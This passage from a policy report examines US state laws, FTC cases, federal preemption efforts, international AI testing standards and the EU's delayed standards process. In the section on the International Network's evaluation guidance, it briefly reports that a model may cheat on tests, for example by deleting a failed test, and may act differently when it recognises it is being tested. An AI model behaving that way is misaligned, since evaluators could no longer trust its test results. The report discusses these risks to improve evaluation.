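These changes address the complaint about the neighbour better than the complaint about standards. Still, an audit without an outside pass mark can be useful. Auditors see unredacted documents, and they must report material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Such an audit could reveal that a company skipped a promised test, which outsiders would otherwise struggle to discover.

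The Illinois text also lets federal guidance replace the state's requirements. The state's emergency management agency can designate a federal law, regulation or "guidance document", and a developer can then choose to comply with that instead. A developer that makes this choice and departs from the guidance breaks Illinois law. To qualify, the document must set rules on incident reporting and require independent audits at least as strict as the state's. None of the NIST documents described so far does this.

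### Safe harbours in Texas and Colorado

A safe harbour protects a company from liability or penalties if it follows a named standard or framework. The standard remains voluntary, but companies have a reason to use it.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024, the best-known example, required companies that used AI for important decisions, such as hiring or lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that a company could demonstrate that care with a risk management programme consistent with NIST's framework. The Act also offered a defence to a company that found and corrected a violation while following NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent.

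That safe harbour never took effect, because Colorado postponed the Act until June 2026 and replaced it before then. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law, SB 26-189, on 14 May. LawFuel reports that it passed the House by 57 votes to 6 and the Senate by 34 to 1, and that it drops the mandatory risk programmes tied to NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, the law also removes the duty of care, the annual impact assessments and the special defences.

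Colorado's removal of the duties matters more than its removal of the defences, because companies don't need a defence against duties they no longer have. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* criticises the removal of "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado's ordinary laws against discrimination still apply, but companies now have less reason to look for bias before someone complains.

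The new law requires notices and documentation, and gives consumers rights, when an automated tool "materially" influences an important decision. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). An employer in Denver that uses the hiring tool will have to tell applicants about it. Following NIST's framework might help the employer prepare the documents, but gives it no special protection.

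Texas still has a safe harbour. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025 and in force since January 2026, bans a few harmful uses of AI. One of its defences applies only if a company discovers its own violation through an internal review and also "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised risk framework.

The hiring company would rarely need this defence. Texas bans AI developed or used with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results alone do not prove intent. The tool that found 60 per cent of the qualified men and 40 per cent of the qualified women would probably not break the Texas law, unless someone could show that the company intended to discriminate unlawfully.

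Because the Texas law refers to the latest version of the profile, NIST can change what a Texas company must do to qualify for the legal defence. The White House could therefore affect a defence under state law by having NIST rewrite the profile. The problem is smaller because a company could instead rely on another recognised framework, such as ISO/IEC 42001.

### Courts and the Federal Trade Commission

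A court can treat a published standard as evidence of reasonable care, but it does not have to accept common practice as a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but the court still held the owner responsible, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could similarly find that an AI developer should have run a test that NIST had not yet recommended.

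Employment law has a closer example for the hiring tool. In 1978 four federal agencies adopted guidelines that treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Congress never enacted that figure, but courts have used it as a rule of thumb. The first version of the hiring tool, with its ratio of 0.64, would fall below the threshold. In April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to give adverse-impact cases low priority, but applicants can still sue under the statute. They may also be able to sue the vendor. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a claim to proceed against Workday, which sells software for screening applicants, on the theory that it had acted as an agent of the employers that used it.

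The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act does not require companies to follow NIST's framework, but the FTC can take action against a company that falsely advertises that it does. Section 5 of the Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices.

In December 2024 the FTC brought a case against IntelliVision, which had advertised its face recognition software as having "zero gender or racial bias". The complaint cited NIST tests in which the software's error rates varied with people's sex and region of birth. IntelliVision had no duty to reach any particular score, but NIST's measurements helped show that its advertising was wrong.

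In April 2025 the FTC announced a case against Workado, which had claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98 per cent accurate. Independent testing found that the tool was 53 per cent accurate on general text. The claim failed partly because the developers had built the model for academic writing and tested it on narrower material than customers would use. The hiring company would run a similar risk if it advertised results from one employer's applications as its tool's general accuracy.

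Vague claims about following voluntary guidance carry less legal risk for a company than specific ones. NIST does not certify companies, so "aligned with the NIST framework" has no agreed meaning. The FTC would have a much stronger case against a company that claimed to test for bias every year but had never done so.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Since December 2025 the Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI. Under the doctrine of preemption, a valid federal law displaces state laws that conflict with it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that the administration has acted through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute.

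Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and denied certain federal broadband funds to states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous". In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law implicitly overrides laws such as Colorado's where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to do this.

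A researcher at the GW Regulatory Studies Center concludes that federal pressure helped to narrow laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas but did not stop those in California, New York and Illinois. Federal pressure was probably only part of the reason Colorado narrowed its law. In October 2025, two months before the order, the governor set up the working group that designed the replacement, and the state had already delayed the original Act. Colorado changed its law before any court ruled on the lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, so the administration's legal theory remains untested there.

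These actions all leave NIST's documents in place. If a court struck down SB 53, developers in California would no longer have to explain how they use national standards, but companies could still promise to follow NIST's guidance.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have overridden, for three years, state laws on developing AI models but not those on using them (Roll Call, 2026). The draft would also have established CAISI, NIST's centre for testing advanced models, in statute and given it the job of licensing auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

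Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, went to House committees on 23 July, as LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records. It would replace the states' standards clause with a federal one. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), developers' frameworks would have to incorporate "widely-accepted" national, international and industry methods. The frameworks would also have to meet minimum requirements, which a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write.

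These minimum requirements would give auditors part of what Illinois lacks. The under secretary could take them from NIST's guidance, which would then bind developers directly, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The largest developers would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two verifiers could agree on every test result and still reach different judgments, because the summary includes no method for weighing a faster cancer drug against a small chance of a pandemic.

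The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to address catastrophic risk, and its sponsors aim this clause at the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The safe harbour in Texas would probably survive, because that state's law deals with other harms. In November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which stricter state laws would stand. Illinois could then keep its audits if they were more protective than the federal ones, but someone would have to decide which audit was stricter. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and the sponsors are rewriting the bill.

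### How voluntary is the guidance in practice?

The answer depends on who the company is and what it has already promised.

| Situation | Does the company have to follow NIST's guidance? |
|---|---|
| The hiring company sells to a private employer | No, unless the employer's contract requires it |
| A company faces a case under the Texas AI law | No, but following the Generative AI Profile can support a defence |
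| The hiring company sells to a federal agency | Only if the contract requires it |
| A large developer publishes a safety framework in California | Only the guidance it has promised to follow |

NIST's AI guidance is voluntary for the company selling the hiring tool. The company can ignore all of it and still sell to most American employers, though it must obey discrimination law and advertise honestly. For the largest developers, guidance is voluntary only until they publish their frameworks. After that, they cannot quietly drop the guidance they chose to adopt.

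NIST's wording also limits how binding its guidance can become. SP 800-171 consists of requirements that a contractor either meets or does not, so the Defense Department could score contractors on them. Much of the AI guidance consists of suggestions that evaluators consider a practice or weigh one aim against another. A developer could promise to follow such a document, briefly consider each suggestion and reject most of them, and a court would struggle to find a breach.

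## What do the international bodies add?

International bodies add test methods that evaluators can use in both the United States and the European Union, but they have published little on testing the most capable models for danger. SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee on AI, often takes several years to produce a formal standard, which countries approve by vote. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, publishes advice much faster, but nobody has to follow it.

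### How SC 42 works

ISO records that it and IEC set up SC 42 in 2017 and that ANSI, the American member of ISO, runs the committee's secretariat. ANSI organises meetings and ballots in that role, but the United States does not get an extra vote. In December 2020 the committee had 31 participating members, 16 observers and six published standards, according to an archived ISO page. By July 2026, Portail Qualité counted 44 published standards and 48 in development.

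The EU has no vote in SC 42, but the European Commission is a liaison member and can read and comment on the committee's documents. The European Trade Union Confederation and MLCommons, an organisation that builds AI benchmarks, can do the same. The national standards bodies of EU countries vote separately and do not take instructions from the Commission.

A standard begins as a proposal, which a majority of member countries must support. Experts in a working group then write a first draft. Later drafts go to the member countries, which form their opinions through national "mirror committees", according to BIS, India's standards bureau. The final draft of a technical specification needs a two-thirds majority of the participating members that vote. There were 31 such members in 2020, so if all had voted, 21 would have had to approve.

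International specifications can take years to develop. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an overview of how to test AI systems, apparently took almost four. AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC NP TS 12831* lists a project with the same scope from January 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and this appears to be the same document under an earlier number. Countries voted on the final draft for eight weeks, from 9 June to 4 August 2025, and ISO published the specification that November.

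Another part of the series, on verification and validation, has taken nearly as long and was still unfinished in early 2026. A project with the same scope dates from July 2022, according to AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 17847*. ISS's *ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3.2* shows that the part reached a second version of its final draft in February 2026.

### The testing standards

| Text | Subject | Latest known state |
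|---|---|---|
| TS 42119-2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published in November 2025 |
| TS 42119-3 | Verification and validation | Second final draft, February 2026 |
| TS 42119-7 | Red-teaming | Registered in April 2025; early drafting |
| TS 42119-8 | Quality of systems that generate text | Early drafting |
| 4213 | Measuring performance | Specification from 2022; successor in preparation |
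| 24029-3 | Robustness, using statistics | Draft for comment, February 2026 |
| 25059 | Qualities an AI system should have | Edition from 2023; revision in preparation |
| 42006 | Bodies that audit AI management systems | Published in 2025 |

The 42119 series applies existing software testing standards, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI. The published overview (ISO, 2025) takes a risk-based approach, in which an organisation identifies what could go wrong and chooses its tests accordingly. Suppose the hiring company is worried that irrelevant details affect its tool's results. It could use metamorphic testing, a technique from the older series that is useful when nobody knows the right answer. The tester changes something that should not matter, such as the order in which an applicant lists two languages, and checks that the result stays the same, so a recruiter does not have to label the application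 first.

Like NIST's TEVV-Athlon, this approach helps a company design its own tests more than it helps a buyer compare products.

The robustness series, 24029, covers both mathematical proof and sampling. With formal methods, an engineer tries to prove that no change within a set range can alter the system's answer. NIST considers such proofs generally out of reach for large models, so the hiring company would have to rely on statistics. If it tried 500 random scanning faults and none changed the tool's decision, it could be 95 per cent confident that such faults change fewer than about 0.6 per cent of decisions. That figure would not cover an applicant who deliberately searches for a change that alters the decision. BSI put the part on statistical methods, *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3* (2026), out for comment in February.

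ISO/IEC 25059 adds qualities such as transparency and robustness to a general model of software quality, but leaves evaluators to decide how to measure each one. The successor to ISO/IEC TS 4213 will also cover systems that predict numbers or group similar items.

ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard. It could help in Illinois, where the law requires competent auditors but AI safety auditing is not a recognised profession. However, it covers audits of a company's management, so an auditor who meets it may still not know how to judge an experiment on biological weapons.

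### General-purpose models

Little of SC 42's work is specifically about general-purpose models. Portail Qualité lists 24 major standards or series, 11 published and 13 in development. Only two have generative AI in their titles, and both are unfinished. One gives guidance on the quality of generated output and the other on the risks of generative systems. A third, TS 42119-8, is listed only as part of its series. General documents such as the testing overview also apply to language models, so counting titles understates the relevant work.

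Singapore proposed TS 42119-8 to make tests of generative AI more consistent, according to MLex's *Singapore proposes global standard for generative-AI testing*. The planned specification covers the quality, including safety, of systems that answer written prompts with text. According to ISO, the specification's methods include red-teaming, and it also contains advice on interpreting and documenting results.

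The red-teaming specification, TS 42119-7, covers how to identify ways of attacking a system, plan the exercise and report what the attackers found, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*. If it takes as long as the testing overview, it will appear in early 2029, too late for a developer choosing a red-teaming method today. A delay could also hold up the work that builds on it.

### From international text to European standard

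Two agreements let European bodies reuse international standards. The Vienna Agreement of 1991 links ISO with CEN, and the Frankfurt Agreement of 2016 links the IEC with CENELEC. Under both, the European side can adopt a finished international text, or the two sides can develop one together and vote on the same draft in parallel. If the European vote succeeds, the national bodies must publish the text as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

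JTC 21, the European committee on AI, has to consider adopting SC 42's standards, but its main purpose is to support EU "legislation, policies, principles, and values", according to Portail Qualité. That explains why it has worked with SC 42 on logging formats but wrote its own standard on risk management.

The United States has no vote in CEN or CENELEC, but these agreements let its experts influence European standards by helping to write SC 42 texts that Europe later adopts. The Commission still controls the standards' legal effect, because it decides which ones to request and cite.

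The 42119 documents in the table face a further obstacle because they are technical specifications, a format for subjects that are still developing, and only a full European standard can become a harmonised standard. Europe could adopt the red-teaming text as a specification, and developers could use it as evidence of careful work, but the specification would not shift the burden of proof to an authority.

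The format matters less in the United States, where a federal agency could put the same red-teaming specification into a contract as soon as ISO published it.

### Zero drafts

NIST has tried to speed up international standards by writing the first version itself, through a "zero drafts" project it announced in March 2025. NIST explains that people who ask for AI standards want them quickly but also want more kinds of expertise involved, which tends to slow the work.

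For each topic, NIST publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a full draft and revises it. It then submits the text to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If INCITS/AI proposes the project and SC 42 accepts it, other countries can change anything in the text. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) says NIST expects to be "just one voice among many" at that stage.

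The project has two topics, documentation and testing. The documentation draft reached its first full version in July 2026, and NIST took comments on it until 16 September. The testing draft was still an outline on 30 July. NIST does not seem to have submitted either draft to a standards body yet. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the TEVV-Athlon draft of August 2026 as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. The TEVV-Athlon draft overlaps with the testing outline and may supply material for it.

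Sixteen months from announcement to a first full draft is slow for a project meant to save time. The project could still help if most of the delay in SC 42 comes from writing, because the committee would start with a complete text, but it would help much less if the delay comes from disagreement between countries. If work on the documentation standard starts in January 2027 and takes as long as the testing overview, the standard would appear in late 2030.

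The documentation draft contains templates for describing datasets and models to the public. It uses ISO's vocabulary, in which "shall" marks something a company must do to claim conformity and "should" marks advice. Amironesei and Dunietz point out that openness has drawbacks. For example, evaluation results that help a buyer judge a model may also help an attacker.

The draft covers only a model's architecture and parameters (the numbers it learned in training). It omits the rest of the system, including filters that block dangerous answers, so two products with the same model and very different safeguards could have the same model documentation. NIST's reason is that practices for documenting whole systems are less mature. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, objected that many of the greatest risks come from interactions between components, according to CADE's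 *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. The group had found several research frameworks that NIST could use. Its objection is especially strong for the hiring tool, where a harmless model could produce unfair shortlists because another component misreads foreign qualifications.

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) is even more cautious. It would define terms and help organisations choose an approach, but leave particular test methods to an appendix because the field is "developing too rapidly" to standardise them. It treats testing as one method of evaluation, alongside others such as user interviews. It also warns that some common uses of "red teaming" in AI conflict with the term's meaning in other fields.

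### A network without votes

The International Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It took its present name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the United Kingdom also became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

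The members first published areas of agreement in February 2026. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists eight, including clear objectives, repeatable methods, estimates of uncertainty and headline findings that non-specialists can understand. The members also agreed that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work in one language and fail in another.

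They left five questions open, including how to test a whole system and how much to publish. Individual members have since proposed answers. Canada's institute recommends being as transparent as possible while withholding sensitive material, such as test questions on biological weapons. France's institute advises evaluators with little money to start with light tests and ask which results would change a decision, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

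In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul and completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The Network went from a list of agreed principles to detailed advice in about five months. It could work this quickly partly because it has only ten members and chose a narrow subject.

### What the Network took from NIST and what it added

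The guidance is for outside evaluators who use existing tests that a computer can grade. It follows the order of NIST AI 800-2, the American draft on benchmarks, and repeatedly refers readers to that draft for detail. It keeps three of NIST's four principles for designing a test and covers the fourth, performance optimisation, under the more common name of elicitation. One of its examples is a hiring application, for which one employer may want high recall and another high precision.

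Its most practical addition is the advice to use two to five questions for first experiments and 70 to 80 per cent for tuning prompts and settings, and to keep back 20 to 30 per cent for the final score.

To see how much a separate final set matters, suppose the hiring company tries 20 prompts on its 100 old applications. Each prompt has a true accuracy of 70 per cent on those applications, but chance moves each score by about 1.3 points. The highest of the 20 scores will average about 72.4 per cent. If the company reports that score, it will claim an improvement that does not exist. On a fresh set of applications, the winning prompt would average 70 per cent.

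Splitting the applications into separate sets makes the final score less precise. With four applications for experiments, 72 for tuning and 24 for the final score, the standard error for the wider population rises from 2.4 points to about 4.9, so the 95 per cent interval around a score of 70 would run from roughly 60 to 80 per cent. The company needs 100 applications in the final set to regain its earlier precision. It does not need to enlarge the tuning set in proportion, because the Network treats its percentages as a rule of thumb and considers the absolute number of tuning questions more important. The company could therefore manage with 176 applications in all.

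The Network also warns about less obvious sources of error:

- Two companies may host the same model with different settings, so evaluators should record which provider they used and compare early results with published scores.
- A model may cheat, for instance by finding the answers online or deleting a test that it fails.
- A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, and it may not mention this in its answer.
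- A language model that grades answers may be biased, so people should check a sample of its grades.

Each of these could make a dangerous model look safe or a weak one look capable. The third is the hardest to fix because, as the Network acknowledges, researchers have no established way yet to measure awareness that a model does not express.

### What it leaves out

The guidance does not cover red-teaming, human uplift studies, or propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also does not cover expert capability assessments, most problems specific to testing agents, or how to build new tests or interpret results. For uplift studies, it refers readers to RAND's work.

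An evaluator could therefore follow it perfectly without learning whether a model helps a novice, whether its safeguards work or whether its score is dangerously high. The Network says it may cover these areas later, and plans to focus on agents next. NIST's November draft on uplift studies could become the starting point for an international text, as AI 800-2 did.

The advice on languages and cultures also largely disappeared between February and July. The July guidance contains no specific method for testing a model in more than one language, although several members have more than one official language.

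### Do the two sides agree on method?

In a footnote on validity, the guidance lists the three qualities that Appendix 3 of the EU's Code of Practice requires of evaluations. The Network does not claim that following its guidance satisfies the Code, but much of the same work would be useful for both.

| Question | NIST AI 800-2 | The Network's guidance | Appendix 3 of the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
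| Should tests resemble real use? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How hard should evaluators try to bring out a model's abilities? | It depends on the objective | It depends on the objective | At least as hard as the state of the art, and as likely attackers |
| Does it cover attacks on safeguards? | It is about benchmarks | No | Yes, developers must test safeguards |
| Who has to follow it? | Nobody, unless they promise to | Nobody | Companies that signed the Code's safety chapter |

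American and European institutions agree on how to run an automated capability test. The EU belongs to the Network, and the AI Office's safety unit wrote one of the accompanying posts, according to ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*. A developer could define what its test measures, keep its tuning data separate and report uncertainty once, then use the results both in discussions with CAISSI and in its report to the AI Office.

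This agreement is weaker evidence that the methods are right than ten separate endorsements would be, because the guidance relies heavily on NIST, Britain's institute and a small group of researchers whose work also informs the others. It also covers the least controversial part of evaluation. Nobody has much political reason to oppose keeping a tuning set separate, but deciding how much help a model may give a would-be attacker would force governments to choose an acceptable risk.

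Even the vocabulary is not settled. The Network uses "evaluation" for a set of tasks, which it acknowledges others call a benchmark, while NIST's testing outline uses "evaluation" for the whole activity. SC 42 could help, because agreeing on definitions is one of its strengths.

### Strategic aims

The United States openly treats AI standards as a field of competition. In its March 2026 presentation, NIST linked the zero drafts to the AI Action Plan's instruction to use America's position in standards bodies to "vigorously advocate" approaches that promote innovation. According to the plan, international bodies have promoted burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for face recognition and surveillance. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists the centre's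 aims in the Network as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence.

The European Commission's 2022 strategy on standardisation ties Europe's competitiveness, technological sovereignty and values to its success in international standards work. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, standards writers are to take account of international standards that are consistent with the Union's values, fundamental rights and interests. The EU therefore wants international agreement, but keeps the right to write its own standard when an international one does not fit its law.

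China's national standardisation outline of 2021 calls for China to play a larger part in ISO, the IEC and ITU. In 2024, its industry ministry and other agencies set targets for China to write at least 50 new national and industry AI standards and take part in at least 20 international ones by 2026. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 supports standards work through the same three bodies. China votes in SC 42 but does not belong to the Network, so any agreement on testing that includes China is more likely to come from SC 42.

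None of the three can impose a text on SC 42 with its vote alone. They can gain influence by sending experts and supplying good drafts early, as the United States is trying to do with zero drafts and Singapore has done with generative AI. This competition could be useful if it produces better drafts. National aims are hard to find in the technical advice itself, since a rule about separating test questions works the same way in Washington, Brussels and Beijing. Those aims matter more in the choice of what to standardise first, such as documentation or the testing of safeguards.

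## Who gets a say in writing the standards, and why are they late?

Anyone can comment on a draft European AI standard once it reaches public enquiry, but the experts who write the drafts have much more influence. Many of them work for technology companies or consultancies. The standards are late partly because those experts began before the law was final and then struggled to agree. The Commission also found problems when it reviewed the drafts in February 2025.

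A committee can publish a standard sooner if it consults fewer people or postpones their objections. But a slow process also excludes people, because consumer groups can rarely afford to send someone to meetings for years.

### The missed deadline

In its first request, in May 2023, the Commission gave CEN and CENELEC 23 months, until 30 April 2025, to write standards on ten subjects. Meeting that deadline would have left developers 15 months to prepare before the first high-risk duties began in August 2026. The draft on quality management was the first of the main texts to reach public enquiry, six months after the deadline.

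Others were much further behind. In November 2025, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that working drafts on datasets and bias might be ready in December. The group on risk management was still dealing with requests to reconsider parts of its text.

Some of the delay came from quality problems. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. The officials found problems with the drafts' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together. Their checklist calls for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and for tests that other people can reproduce. A clause telling the hiring company to test "a sufficient number" of applications would probably fail, but it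 would have a better chance if it explained how to calculate the number from an acceptable margin of error.

The Commission has a legal reason to be strict about draft standards. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and emphasised the Commission's duty to monitor their development. The Commission then tightened its procedures. Sending back a weak draft can delay a standard by months, but citing it would give its mistakes legal effect.

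Other projects also competed for the experts' time. On 30 September 2025 the technical board of CEN and CENELEC, which supervises their whole programme, stopped registering new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request. The pause was to last until the requested standards had been through public enquiry and the responsible working groups had dealt with the comments.

### The shortcuts of October 2025

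Two weeks later the board went further, adopting two exceptional measures intended to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*.

The first was a small drafting group of experts already active in JTC 21, which would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The full working groups would then receive each draft for information and final comments. A few people can settle the wording faster than a large meeting can, but this arrangement also favours those who were already taking part, since an organisation that had not yet found the money to do so could not join.

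The second measure lets CEN and CENELEC publish a standard without the usual formal vote if the national bodies respond positively to the public enquiry. The two organisations then leave comments from the enquiry until the next version.

A women's organisation might use the enquiry on the bias standard to ask that developers report selection rates for all applicants as well as for qualified ones. The drafters would normally consider this request before the final vote, but under the shortcut they would consider it after publication. If the Commission cited the standard in the meantime, the hiring company could follow it, report the favourable ratio of 0.92 and leave out the 0.79.

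Some safeguards remain. National bodies can reject the draft at the enquiry stage, and the Commission can refuse to cite the resulting standard. CEN and CENELEC say they consulted the EU-funded organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and environmental groups. Even so, ETUC reports that some JTC 21 experts were concerned about the board's decisions, and that the committee's chair prepared an implementation plan in response.

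EN 18286, the first standard to finish, did not use the second shortcut. Its enquiry was due to close on 22 January 2026, the drafters then revised the text, and the formal vote closed on 11 June. The shortcut might have saved almost five months, but the first edition would not have reflected readers' comments.

The measures have not achieved their target. By early December 2026, EN 18286 was still the only finished text among the main standards.

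### Moving the law's dates

The EU postponed the duties partly because the standards were late, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The regulation also cites delays in setting up national authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment, so finishing the standards on time might not have been enough to prevent the postponement.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date | Delay |
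|---|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the AI Act, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products under EU safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for hiring tools were due to begin. Until then, a careful company had to prepare for the original date without knowing whether it would apply.

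The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published the previous November, would instead have started the duties after the Commission decided that enough support for compliance was available, such as standards, common specifications or guidelines. The duties would have applied six months after that decision for listed uses and twelve months after it for AI in products. In the proposal, the dates that later became law were only the latest possible start dates, which would have applied even if the Commission never made a decision.

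If the Commission had decided on 1 March 2027 that the support was adequate, the hiring company's duties would have begun on 1 September, three months earlier than under the adopted text. The proposal could therefore have protected applicants sooner, and the duties would not have begun early unless companies had some guidance. But companies would have had to plan around a decision that might come at any time.

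A variable date would also have given some companies a reason to slow the drafting, because their employees help write the standards. The fixed dates should remove that incentive, but companies may now suspect that legislators will postpone the duties again if the standards are late again.

The delay mostly harms people outside the committee. The hiring company gains 16 months to sell its tool without meeting the high-risk requirements, although discrimination law still applies. The exemption for versions already on sale extends that benefit.

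The amendment also creates more work for the standards bodies. It calls for joint standards that cover both the AI Act and product safety laws. These are supposed to build on cited AI standards, most of which do not exist yet.

The Commission may adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications, when standards are missing. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage, but was considering guidance. Guidance would be quicker to publish, but would not give the hiring company a presumption of conformity.

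### How much of JTC 21 is industry?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21. Euronews (2025) reported that 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55 per cent of the total. Civil society had 9 per cent, or about 13 people. Microsoft and IBM had four members each, Google at least three and Amazon two, so these four American companies had about as many members as all of civil society.

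The count is hard to check because CEN and CENELEC do not publish the experts' employers. According to the European Commission, even the members' list on the committee's internal platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. Anyone counting industry members has to find their employers elsewhere and decide how to classify them.

The Commission, however, says that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts make up more than half of JTC 21. It cites the results of a questionnaire that the committee's task group on inclusiveness sent to members in March 2025.

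Both figures could be right. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped the 24 consultants with industry, but a self-employed consultant might describe herself as independent in a questionnaire. If all 24 did so, industry's share would fall from 55 to 38 per cent. The two counts may also cover different people, since not everyone answers a questionnaire. Outsiders can't easily resolve the difference because the results are on a platform that requires a login.

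Classifying a consultant requires knowing who their clients are, because one who advises hospitals has different interests from one who advises a company selling face recognition. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore wants consultants to disclose their clients, which would be more informative than another count of job titles.

Standards written largely by industry are not necessarily weak. The Commission argues that the work requires industry's technical knowledge and that companies are the main users of the standards. For example, an engineer who has tested hiring tools will know that scanned CVs cause errors, which a lawyer for job applicants may not know. But the engineer's employer would have to pay for any additional test, and few people represent the applicants who might benefit from it when the standards are written.

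National standards bodies vote on standards, so 78 industry experts cannot adopt one by themselves. The experts influence a standard earlier, when they propose the tests and exceptions that everyone else then discusses.

### The experience of unions, consumers and small firms

Civil society groups hold some important positions. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group that produced EN 18286. An ETUC representative chairs the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) notes that ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

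About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). They included representatives of unions, consumers, small firms, equality bodies and children's rights groups. Small organisations can also take part through national delegations, as staff from the non-profit SaferAI did at this meeting.

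Following the work is harder than attending one meeting. If each of JTC 21's five working groups met for two hours a week, 45 weeks a year, attending every meeting in the 29 months between the first request and the first public enquiry would take more than 1,000 hours, plus time to read drafts. A large company could divide this among four employees, while a union might have one person, who also has to cover other subjects.

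EU funding reduces the difference. The European Commission gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year, ETUC €366,000 and the environmental coalition ECOS €833,000, while Small Business Standards received €1.65 million. These sums cover all their standards work, not just AI. ECOS seems mainly to monitor the AI work without joining the technical discussions.

The Commission's evaluation of the system found that EU funding mostly offsets these organisations' costs, but that long procedures and the cost of taking part remain among their main difficulties. A shorter process could therefore help them if the time saved comes from fewer meetings and clearer requests. Skipping the stage where drafters answer outside comments also saves time, but it puts these organisations at a disadvantage.

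### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory had already questioned the European Commission about the committee's secrecy. The Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) described transparency as a key principle of standard-setting. The group complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025, and she opened an inquiry in September. Her office oversees EU institutions, so she investigated the Commission's supervision rather than CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations.

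The complainant wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups, which would mean publishing minutes, working documents and experts' affiliations. CEN and CENELEC currently tell participants not to share working documents with outsiders. Under their code of conduct, participants may not reveal without permission who said something in a meeting, or who that person works for, unless the official minutes include it.

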